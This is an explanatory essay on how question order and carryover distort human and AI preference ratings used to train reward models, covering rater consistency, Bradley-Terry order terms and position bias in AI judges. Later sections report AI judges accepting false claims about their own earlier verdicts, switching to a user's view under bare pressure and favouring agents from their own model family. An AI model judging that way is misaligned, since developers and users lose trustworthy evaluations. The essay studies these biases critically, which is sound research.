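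One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. But the average scores for the two requests were 80 and 65, so raters as a group seem to have considered one worse than the other. A pair of requests about finding weaknesses in an app is better evidence of wavering. Their average scores were almost equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22 percent of raters scored them more than 30 points apart.

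To identify inconsistent raters, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm. They compared the spread of each person's scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that person's scores. If the two spreads were similar, they took this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

This measure may penalise careful raters. Li, Mire and their team chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a rater who judges how dangerous each prompt is might give five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Those scores would look less consistent than five scores of 80 from a rater who reacts only to the topic.

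On this measure, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The headline figure seems to add these together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent. A developer who filters out inconsistent raters would see only the 17 changes.

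Some of those verdict changes might happen with any smaller group of raters, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts change when a random half of the raters is removed. The choice of prompts also made changes likely, because the designers aimed to take 64 percent of the prompts from the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale. An ordinary dataset with more clear-cut cases would probably have fewer changes.

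Filtering could also remove a point of view. The raters who looked inconsistent tended to be more lenient. In the original analysis of PluriHarms, more educated, male and liberal raters also tended to be more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so their filter probably wouldn't exclude any one demographic group. But it would still make the remaining ratings stricter, whether the lenient raters were careless or saw less harm. The researchers acknowledge they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

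People who disagree with the majority may still be consistent in their own judgments. Chew and colleagues reanalysed 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and two months later they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own. For ambiguous pairs, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times higher than for other pairs, but the odds that the person who wrote it later rejected it were about a third lower. The researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the labels, which may have produced part of both results. Still, a developer who used agreement with the majority to find unstable raters could easily remove people with a stable minority view.

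### Are preferences built during the question?

It is unclear from these findings what a developer should conclude when a rater changes an answer. The rater may have had no opinion, which is called a "non-attitude", a term from Philip Converse's research. Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly correlated from one interview to the next. He concluded that many people had no stable opinion to report. They may have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

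Another possibility, consistent with Zaller and Feldman's model, is that people build a preference while answering. Preference reversals are some of the best evidence for this. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people chose A over B but assigned B a higher value. If people were looking up a finished preference, choosing and valuing should give the same order. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up to the work on coherent arbitrariness, goes further and argues that people may not reliably know whether even a familiar experience is pleasant.

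A constructed preference can still be informative. A rater who chooses A over B in 75 percent of the situations where the question comes up has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Two independent answers from such a rater would agree only 62.5 percent of the time, so modest agreement doesn't make the answers worthless. The three-day result fits this view, because people who picked their favoured response 80 percent of the time, with no ties and no memory of the first answer, would agree with themselves in 68 percent of comparisons.

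Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences, but not when the rater has no preference to reveal or when answers vary because of wording or presentation order.

Question order is a problem because a rater's average preference depends on the mix of pairs that came before. Suppose a rater chooses response A 90 percent of the time after a pair that draws attention to accuracy and 60 percent of the time after a pair that draws attention to tone. The average is 75 percent only if both situations are equally common. If the developer always shows the accuracy pair first, the result will be close to 90 percent, and repeating the test in the same order will give about the same result.

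## What do reward models learn from order-dependent answers?

The standard Bradley-Terry model explains each choice only by the scores of the two responses. If order also affects the choice, its influence either ends up in the scores or looks like random error. Adding a term for order to the formula shows which happens.

### Adding order to the Bradley-Terry model

This is easiest on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 73 percent has 1 and 88 percent has 2. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing response *i* over response *j* are just the score difference, r_i − r_j. With three terms for order, the formula becomes

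log-odds(i over j) = (r_i − r_j) + a·x + b·y + u.

The position term is a·x, where x is 1 if response *i* comes first and −1 if it comes second, and *a* measures how much coming first helps a response. Davidson and Beaver proposed this term in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, compare it to home advantage in sport. In HelpSteer2, the second response won 53 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties, so *a* would be about −0.12 if position alone explained this.

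The previous-answer term is *b*·*y*, where *y* is 1 if the rater's last answer points towards *i*, −1 if it points towards *j*, and 0 if it points to neither. The analyst has to define "points towards", which could mean that the rater last chose the same side of the screen or the same type of response, such as the shorter one. Raters tend to repeat themselves if *b* is positive and switch if it is negative.

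The session term, *u*, is a rater's leaning that lasts for a whole session and averages zero across sessions. For example, an impatient rater may favour short responses all morning. A bad mood that lowers the rater's opinion of both responses equally has no effect, because a comparison depends only on the difference between them. For the same reason, as Cattelan explains, a judge's age can enter a model of comparisons only if it affects some options more than others. With yes-or-no labels, a bad mood can change the labels, and the session term measures how strict the rater is that day.

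### What remains after balancing positions

Suppose response *i* is truly better by 1.0, the pull towards the first position is also 1.0, and a developer shows each order to half of the raters. When *i* comes first, the log-odds are 2 and raters choose it 88 percent of the time. When it comes second, the two effects cancel and raters choose it 50 percent of the time. Overall, *i* wins 69 percent of the comparisons, so a reward model that ignores position would learn a score difference of 0.80 instead of 1.0.

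Balancing the positions identified the right winner but understated its lead, because the curve relating log-odds to probability is steeper near 50 percent. Raising the log-odds from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points, while lowering them from 1 to 0 removes 23. A developer who recorded the order could average the log-odds instead of the percentages, which gives the correct difference of 1.0.

The pull in this example is much stronger than in HelpSteer2. With a pull of 0.12, a true difference of 1.0 would come out as 0.997.

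Errors from response order sometimes cancel completely. If two responses are equally good and each comes first equally often, each wins 50 percent of the time, however strongly raters favor one position. Errors also cancel when raters give scores on a slider. Raters who listened to responses scored the first one about 2.6 points lower than the second, but if every response comes first equally often, each loses the same amount on average.

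Shrinking the differences between scores can slow training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the responses a language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. But they note that developers commonly rescale the scores, which would undo any shrinkage that affected all differences equally. The position effect in the example is slightly uneven. It reduces the difference between nearly equal responses by 21 percent and a difference of 3.0 by 13 percent, so rescaling would leave the smallest differences slightly too small.

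### When the model learns carryover as a preference

Balancing positions helps because position is unrelated to a response's content, but other carryover favours one type of response wherever it appears. Suppose a rating form asks about tone just before the overall choice, and this adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the politer response. Between two otherwise equal responses, the politer one then wins 62 percent of the time in either position, and the reward model learns to score politeness 0.5 higher.

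Training can then magnify the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if reinforcement learning reaches its ideal result, an error of Δ in the score difference multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by exp(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. If order moves a choice from 50 to 53 percent, Δ is 0.12. For illustrative λ values of 0.1 and 0.05, the odds of producing the favoured response rather than the other one would be 3.3 and 11 times what they should be, respectively. Real training stops short of the ideal result.

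Consistency pressure can exaggerate raters' real preferences. Suppose raters favour concise responses by 0.5 in log-odds, which would give those responses 62 percent of the wins. Now suppose that choosing one type of response adds 1.0 to the log-odds of choosing that type next time. Over a long session, concise responses would win 67 percent of the time, and the reward model would learn a difference of 0.73. This happens because raters already choose concise responses more often, so repetition favours them more often. If raters tended to switch just as strongly, concise responses would win only 57 percent of the time, and the model would learn a difference of 0.27. Neither tendency would create a preference if raters had none on average.

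*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied this problem more generally, using "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is not part of the reward model's input. This would include the previous question. The paper proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the model will normally still rank the options by their average value. If it affects the options differently, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

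Suppose 60 percent of comparisons follow a question about accuracy, which makes raters slightly prefer response A. The other 40 percent follow a question about tone, which makes them strongly prefer response B. If raters always choose the response they prefer at that moment, A wins 60 percent of the time, even though B has the higher average value. The clicks don't record how strongly raters preferred the winner.

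Most reward models score one response at a time, so they can't learn to favour a position. Some newer ones read both responses together. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested one of these, RRM-7B, on instruction following. Its accuracy was 75.8 percent in one order and 29.6 percent in the other. The second figure is far below 50 percent, which suggests that the model was often choosing by position, although the test doesn't show whether it learned this from human raters.

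### How much information a session contains

Carryover can also make the answers within a session resemble one another, so that they contain less information than their number suggests. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to groups of raters:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

For answers collected in sessions, the design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of answers per session and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same session. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 answers in sessions of 20, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the answers contain as much information as about 3,450 independent ones. The typical random error in a percentage near 50 rises from 0.5 to 0.85 percentage points.

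With the same correlation, 10,000 answers in sessions of 100 would be worth about 920 independent ones. A session of any length is worth at most ten independent answers, so recruiting more raters helps more than lengthening sessions.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has measured it among RLHF raters. The formula also describes estimates of a single quantity, such as how often raters prefer concise responses, and answers about unrelated prompts may share fewer errors. Correlation makes an estimate less precise but doesn't shift its average, so the main danger in ignoring it is overconfidence. A developer might treat a chance difference between two chatbots as real.

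### Training on reversed labels

To see how much label error reward models could tolerate, Wu trained two small language models as reward models on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset. One had 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the other had 2 billion. In separate runs, Wu reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the training labels at random, then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

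One measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. Wu estimated that reversing 16 percent of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and reversing 33 percent halved it for the larger. The other measure was accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points at 30 percent.

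Wu concludes that ordinary accuracy tests can miss this kind of damage. That is convincing at 10 percent, but less so at 30. The smaller model started only about 17 points above chance, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of what it had learned.

Arithmetic explains much of the contrast between the two measures. Suppose raters prefer one response to another 60 percent of the time, and someone reverses a quarter of the labels at random. The preferred response's share falls to 55 percent, and the score difference halves from 0.41 to 0.20. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and that stays the same.

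Accuracy can also stay stable while individual predictions change, as with the models trained on tweet labels. With 10 percent of the labels reversed, the smaller model's predictions differed from those of the version trained on the original labels on 11 percent of the test pairs, although some of this could be ordinary variation between training runs. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent reversed. When the labels contain less information, a reward model may rely more on superficial features such as length.

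Wu reversed the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins in one test and the 30 percent with the largest margins in another. Reversing the close calls nearly eliminated the reward margin in both models, while reversing the clear cases left it largely intact. This is surprising, because reversing the label on a true toss-up should lose little information. A small margin may instead mean that the model could not clearly rank pairs on which raters had a real preference.

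Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. Picking no longer improved the responses when half of the training labels were reversed, because such labels contain no information. Yet every reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Adding candidates can only raise the highest score, so a rising reward is poor evidence of better responses.

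Random reversals only roughly approximate carryover, because they favour neither a position nor a type of response, and one reversal doesn't make the next more likely. They resemble a balanced position effect, which shrinks differences, more than the effect of a question about tone, which adds a false preference. Wu's test with close calls was more systematic, but it reversed every label in the group, whereas carryover would change only some of them. A shift from 50 to 53 percent changes about 3 percent of the labels, far fewer than the 16 or 33 percent needed to halve the margin. Wu's results are therefore fairly reassuring about small order effects unrelated to content, but they don't measure the harm from effects that favour one type of response.

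### Estimating and removing the order effect

A developer who recorded the order can try to estimate its influence and remove it. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) did this with language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in one batch, and repeated this in 200 random orders. Like the asylum judges, the models tended to accept less often after an acceptance than after a rejection. Gemini accepted 73.0 percent of proposals after a rejection and 66.6 percent after an acceptance.

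Li and Ding described the answers with a serial model, in which each answer can depend on the ones before it:

log-odds of accepting = quality + recent acceptances + first place + batch.

The quality term is a fixed number for each proposal. The second term adds a constant for each recent acceptance. Li and Ding needed to include only the last answer for Gemini and the last three for the other two judges. The first-place term applies only to the proposal that opens a batch, and the batch term makes the judge more lenient or stricter for the whole batch of 30. They then fitted these terms to each judge's 6,000 answers.

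For Gemini, the effect of a previous acceptance was −0.53, so a proposal with an even chance of being accepted after a rejection would have a 37 percent chance after an acceptance. The raw gap is smaller, at 6 points, partly because many proposals were not close calls and partly because lenient batches contain more acceptances throughout, which hides some of the switching. To check the statistical model, Li and Ding used it to predict how often each judge would repeat or switch its answers in 100 new batches. Of the 36 frequencies, 34 fell within the predicted 95 percent ranges.

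Li and Ding then considered the common practice of shuffling the items and averaging the answers. They proved that, given enough batches, averaging identifies the best proposal if its lead is large enough. Over many batches, every proposal takes each place in the order about equally often and follows a similar mix of acceptances and rejections. A better proposal is more likely to be accepted in each of these situations, so it also has a higher average. The size of the lead matters because a proposal never follows itself, so each one has slightly different neighbours.

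Averaging can fail when we compare the average quality of two groups, such as the outputs of two chatbots. Suppose group A's two proposals have log-odds of 1 and −2, and group B's both have log-odds of −0.5, so each group averages −0.5. The judge accepts one group A proposal 73 percent of the time and the other 12 percent, for an average of 42.5 percent. It accepts group B's proposals 37.8 percent of the time. Group A looks almost 5 points better only because its proposals vary more.

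More data makes this mistake look more certain. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality but different amounts of variation. With 30 batches, averaging ranked the more varied group higher in 83 percent of the simulations, and a significance test wrongly found a difference in 18 percent. With 150 batches, these figures rose to 98 and 55 percent. When they fitted the serial model and compared the estimated qualities, a standard test wrongly found a difference about 5 percent of the time. This method detected real differences about as often as averaging did.

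The error in the example with two proposals per group comes entirely from the nonlinear relationship between log-odds and probability. The example contains no order effect, so carryover is not the root of the problem. The result is an error only if the developer wants to know the average quality on the log-odds scale. If the developer wants to know what share of each chatbot's outputs the judge would accept, the acceptance rates are the right measure.

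Li and Ding also tried both approaches on real data. Two statistical methods had each picked out 25 pairs of terms that seemed to be connected in statistics papers. To compare the methods, Li and Ding left out the ten pairs that both had found and had the AI judges decide whether each of the remaining 30 connections, 15 from each method, was meaningful. Earlier human reviewers had preferred one of the methods, GNC-lasso.

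| Judge | Averaging the answers | Fitting the serial model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | GNC-lasso better | GNC-lasso better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No clear difference | GNC-lasso better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Other method better | No clear difference |

The serial model agreed with the human reviewers more often and never significantly contradicted them. But this is one small example, and the human verdict came from the paper in which Li and other colleagues introduced GNC-lasso.

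A Bradley-Terry reward model works with log-odds, so it avoids this averaging error. It would still need terms for order to remove the shrinkage and false preferences that carryover causes.

### Would the correction work for human raters?

*Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a free package that can include an order effect and random effects, which could serve as session terms. Suitable data is harder to get. Li and Ding had 200 answers from each judge about every proposal, in 200 different orders, while HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators per comparison. A reward model can pool information from similar responses to different prompts, but then a mistake in how it scores the text could look like an order effect.

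Carryover would also have to affect all raters in much the same way. If half of the raters tend to repeat their previous answer and half tend to switch, the estimate of *b* may be near zero even though every rater is influenced by their previous answer. Estimating *b* separately for each rater would require a long record from each person.

In Li and Ding's model, an acceptance has the same effect regardless of what the judge accepted or what comes next. Human carryover is often more selective. A contrast effect depends on how extreme the earlier item was, and the norm of evenhandedness applies only to parallel cases, such as jokes about two rival parties. An analyst would have to anticipate these connections and add a term for each.

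The AI judges began each batch with no memory of the previous one, but people remember earlier sessions and differ from one another in lasting ways. Chew and colleagues divide labelling error into parts that come from the item, the annotator's stable tendencies and the situation at the time. If each person works only one session, an analyst can't tell whether an annotator is usually strict or was strict only that day.

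*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests a simpler remedy, scoring each rater's consistency, including across different orders, and giving inconsistent raters less weight in training. But this can't remove a bias that consistent raters share. Extra checks have the same weakness. In an example from *JABER* (2026), an annotator wrongly prefers the longer of two responses, and two later checks may both approve the label because they share the bias towards length.

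### When the data can't reveal the order effect

Suppose every rater judges the same responses in the same order, and the second response has log-odds of acceptance of −0.4. Its quality may be −0.4 with no carryover from the first response, or it may be 0.6 with a carryover effect of −1.0 because the first response was excellent. Collecting more answers in the same order can't show which is true.

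An analyst could look for carryover by comparing how raters who accepted the first response and raters who rejected it judged the second. But lenient raters would accept both responses more often even without carryover. Comparing neighbouring answers with distant ones could help separate the two effects, since leniency affects all of a rater's answers and carryover may mainly affect neighbouring ones. Neither comparison would show the effect of simply having read the first response, because every rater read it.

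*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines clicks on search results, which depend on both a result's relevance and its place on the page. Chen and colleagues proved that if each place is drawn as a dot, and a line joins two dots whenever the same result has appeared in both places, the results' relative relevance can be recovered only if the lines connect all the dots. The same logic applies to raters, with a dot for each situation in which they judge an item, such as "first in the session" or "after a dangerous answer". If everyone sees the same order, each item appears in only one situation and there are no lines.

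A few changes can be enough to close gaps between sets of comparisons. Chen and colleagues recommend moving selected items to new places or assuming that two situations have the same effect. The second option needs no new data, but the assumption may be wrong. They also found that distinguishing more situations makes gaps more likely, so an analyst who adds a separate term for every possible kind of carryover may be unable to estimate any of them. Cattelan describes a similar limit for paired comparisons, where researchers can combine two studies only if they share at least one option.

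A constant position effect is easier to recover, even if no pair appeared in both orders. Suppose raters compared A with B, B with C, and C with A, always seeing the first-named response first, and the first response won 60 percent of the time in each comparison. The three true differences in quality must add up to zero, because they lead from A back to A. The observed log-odds add up to about 1.2, so the position effect must be about 0.4 per comparison, and the three responses are equally good. The comparison between A and B alone would not be enough to separate position from quality.

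If the order was randomized but not recorded, a developer can still tell which response is better, but not by how much. A 69 percent win rate fits a reward difference of 0.80 with no position effect, or a reward difference of 1.0 with a position effect of 1.0. An analyst could reconstruct the sequence of items from timestamps and rater identities, as long as nobody had deleted any items. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, excluded 151 of its 972 main judgments for reasons such as failed attention checks. If a published dataset leaves out such judgments, an analyst may mistake an earlier item for the one the rater saw just before.

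An analyst with no record of question order may still be able to detect that some influence on the labels went unrecorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of scores instead of a single one. Their test data mixed unmarked labels from raters who had judged helpfulness and raters who had judged harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the responses explained 53 percent of the variation in scores for the mixed data, compared with 89 and 77 percent for the two types of label separately. A low figure can reveal a hidden influence, but not whether that influence was question order, differences between raters or something else.

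Even a complete record doesn't show which situation should count as neutral. Li and Ding define a proposal's quality by its chance of acceptance after a rejection. This choice affects two proposals equally, so it doesn't matter when comparing them, but it does matter if a developer wants to know whether a response is acceptable at all. As in the 1948 reporters experiment, each order gives a different level of approval, and the developer has to decide which one to use.

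## Do AI raters avoid these effects?

A developer can have a language model do the judging instead of correcting human answers for order. If each comparison gets a fresh context (the text the model receives before it answers), the model has no memory of the items it judged before, so they can't influence the next judgment. The model can also judge the same two responses in both orders without remembering its first verdict, whereas a person might remember theirs.

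Judging each pair in both orders is also cheap. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, list prices for 21 models used as judges. In April 2026, these ranged from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (pieces of words). At 2,000 input tokens per comparison, judging 10,000 pairs in both orders would cost between $6 and $200, plus a charge for the output.

But developers don't always use fresh contexts. They may put many items in one prompt to save money, or ask a judge follow-up questions in the same conversation. Li and Ding's AI judges, which received 30 research proposals at a time, were less likely to accept a proposal if they had just accepted the one before it.

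### When the first answer stays in view

A model can also be biased toward its own earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. A second prompt offered advice, supposedly from another language model, and asked for a final answer. This prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

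Gemma changed its first answer 13.1 percent of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5 percent of the time when it was hidden. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer. Simple copying doesn't explain why Gemma kept visible answers more often, because it abandoned its first answer 74.5 percent of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with the wrong one in an easier task, picking the even number out of two.

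In another version, the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3 percent). A similar model's answer should be about as reliable as Gemma's own, so the original result looks like consistency pressure rather than a sensible use of evidence. With human reviewers, separating these two explanations requires several groups of people.

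Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a judge is 75 percent sure of an answer, and a source that is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the judge's confidence should fall to 56 percent. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as the rule requires. In this example, that would leave it 27 percent sure. Even opposing advice from a source described as right half the time reversed most of the answers that Gemma held with less than 77 percent confidence. Supporting advice moved its confidence by about the right amount.

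GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers. Both models are old, and they were tested on questions about latitude, which have right answers. The effect could be larger or smaller when current models judge preferences.

In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models on a task without a right answer. A model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, assigned at random. A second agent was told the decision and interpreted the neutral traits, and GPT-4o scored how favourable its interpretations were, from −5 to 5. Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably or neutrally, and all of them described the rejected candidate's unfavourably.

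As evidence, this pattern has the same flaw that Chen and Risen found in Brehm's experiment with household products. A model may have chosen a candidate because it was already inclined to rate that candidate's neutral traits favorably. A small change of wording avoids this problem. When the prompt said that a candidate "was chosen", the chosen candidate scored 2.3 on average and the rejected one −1.6. When it said "was chosen by you", the scores were 3.5 and −2.3, so the gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points. Zhuang and colleagues report statistical tests of the gap under each wording but not of the increase, so the increase is less certain than the gaps.

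They also gave the task to 284 people, most of them university-educated, and found a gap of 4.3 points. They concluded that some models are less biased evaluators than people. But the people knew they had made the choice themselves, so the fairer comparison is with the "by you" wording, where the models' gap was larger than the people's.

### False claims about the first choice

Wu tested whether AI judges would notice a false claim about what they had chosen. Fifteen models each judged 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other response and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. People miss most such swaps, but they have to rely on memory, while the models still had their first reply in the context.

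In a second version, the first reply contained only the letter of the chosen response, without an explanation. Acceptance of the false claims rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. It fell in one model, and six models rejected nearly all the false claims in both versions. Wu concludes that some models catch the false claim only by comparing it with their own explanation. However, the letter alone was enough to show that the claim was false, so the models that accepted it may have failed to check or gone along with the user.

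Open pressure had a much stronger effect. Wu described the model's choice correctly, but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable data, the median rate of switching to the other response was 91.4 percent. A user's opinion is some evidence of what users prefer, so changing a verdict isn't always wrong. But Wu gave no reasons, and a judge that switches to the user's view about nine times out of ten adds little information to that view.

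Wu also reports that models accepted false claims more often when their preference was weak. This measure of strength is doubtful, because Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the dataset's human label, and a model can disagree with people and still have a strong preference. Most of the fifteen models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, although the group included Claude Haiku 4.5.

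Together, these experiments suggest that asking a judge to confirm its verdict in the same conversation is a poor check. The judge is likely to repeat its verdict if nobody disagrees and to switch to the user's view if the user does. Judging the pair again in a new conversation, without the first verdict, avoids both problems.

### Position effects in a fresh context

Even in a fresh context, an AI rater sees one of the two responses first. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected verdicts from three models on 27,734 pairs that people had already judged, after removing prompts with a correct answer. They randomized the order of the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61.2 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1 percent.

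The human choices were split almost exactly evenly between the two positions, so the responses people preferred were not concentrated in second place. The even split does not show that people are free of position effects, because they made their choices when the original datasets were collected. Shuffling the responses afterwards would produce an even split whichever position they had favoured.

The 53 percent for second responses in HelpSteer2 is a better human figure for comparison, although it comes from different pairs and may be partly because the second responses were better. Compared with that figure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are about as affected as people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is affected more. Claude's result is what we would see if it always picked the second response in 22 percent of pairs and ignored position in the rest.

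Norman and colleagues tested newer models on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human judgments. The table shows how far the first response's share of wins was from 50 percent, in either direction, for eight of the 21 judges.

| Judge | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
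| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

The researchers turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these judges might do better in normal use.

A judge that favours the first response in some pairs and the second in others could score near zero on this measure, so it also helps to measure how often a verdict changes when the responses are swapped. Among 16 judges, the median rate of changed verdicts was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7 percent on MT-Bench to 38.0 percent on JudgeBench, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell.

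Repeating a comparison in the same order would not reveal a position effect. Qwen 3 8B had the largest effect of all 21 judges, yet its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable (reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect).

The favoured position also differs between models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 study of two judges, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, whereas all three of Wedgwood's models favoured the second.

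Position matters less when the model can work out the correct answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, and the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed by only 0.1 percentage points. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the correct answer to general-knowledge questions through all four positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 8.1 points when it answered directly, but by 1.5 points when the prompt told it to think step by step. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English with or without that prompt, and by 20.8 points in Chinese even with it. Preference comparisons often have no correct answer, so reasoning may help less there.

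The same experiments show that examples in the prompt can influence a model's answers even in a fresh context. When Li and colleagues put five solved questions at the start of the prompt, the variation for direct answers rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points in DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15.3 to 56.9 points in the tiny Qwen3-1.7B, while GPT-5.2 was hardly affected. They suggest that the correct answers in such examples may be unevenly spread across the four positions.

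### Judging both orders

As with human raters, averaging the log-odds from the two orders recovers a judge's preference. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) proved in *BayesJudge* that half the difference between the two log-odds gives the position effect, provided that the effect is constant. For example, a judge that chooses response A 80 percent of the time when it comes first and 60 percent when it comes second has log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41, so its position effect is 0.49.

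A judge usually gives a verdict rather than a probability, so a developer needs many pairs to estimate the position effect. A simpler rule is to count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order, but this can turn much of the data into ties. In *WARP* (2026), a study of systems that predict public opinion, this rule gave tie rates of 46 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and up to 71 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of those pairs may have been so close that a tie was the right result.

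Order effects can also be small in a well-prepared comparison. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had a model compare full records of coding agents at work, showing it each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.7 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.37 to 0.51 points on five measures, and order never accounted for more than 0.03 points. The judge had a separate written review of each agent's work and was told to treat the reviews as its main evidence. This probably reduced the order effect, but a mistake in a review would influence the verdict in both orders, so swapping the order would not reveal it.

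### What fresh contexts and swapped orders leave behind

The table shows what each precaution can be expected to do.

| Influence on the verdict | Fresh context | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Items judged earlier | Removes it | No help |
| The judge's own earlier verdict | Removes it if the prompt omits the verdict | No help |
| Position within the pair | No help | Mostly cancels it |
| Comparison with the other response | No help unless the judge sees each response alone | No help |
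| Favouring its own model family | No help | No help |
| A bias learned from human answers | No help | No help |

Jeong, Park and colleagues, in *The Comparative Trap*, found that comparing two responses, rather than judging each one separately, strengthened AI judges' preferences for long answers and an authoritative tone. The preference for long answers may have faded, since Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. However, they used only one prompt design.

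AI raters may also favour their own model family, a bias unrelated to question order. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 157 comparisons between agents built on those two models. In 18 percent of the comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5 percent, each preferred the agent from the other judge's family.

A bias learned from human answers is harder to detect. If a question about tone led human raters to favour polite responses, an AI judge trained on their choices could favour politeness in every fresh context and in both orders. It would also give the same verdict if asked again, so it would look reliable. The BERT models trained on tweet labels are a small example. They judged each tweet separately, yet their predictions depended on whether the human raters had used one screen or two.

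It is less clear which biases in today's AI judges came from people. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models learned from human-written training data to favour their own choices. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have taught models to defer too much to disagreement. Neither team tested its explanation. Models probably did not simply copy their position effects from people, because different models favour different positions.

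A developer could test whether AI judges inherit order effects from human data by collecting human answers in two question orders and training several copies of a judge on each set. If the two groups of judges then gave systematically different verdicts on the same pairs, with each pair judged in a fresh context, the difference would have to come from the order in which people answered.

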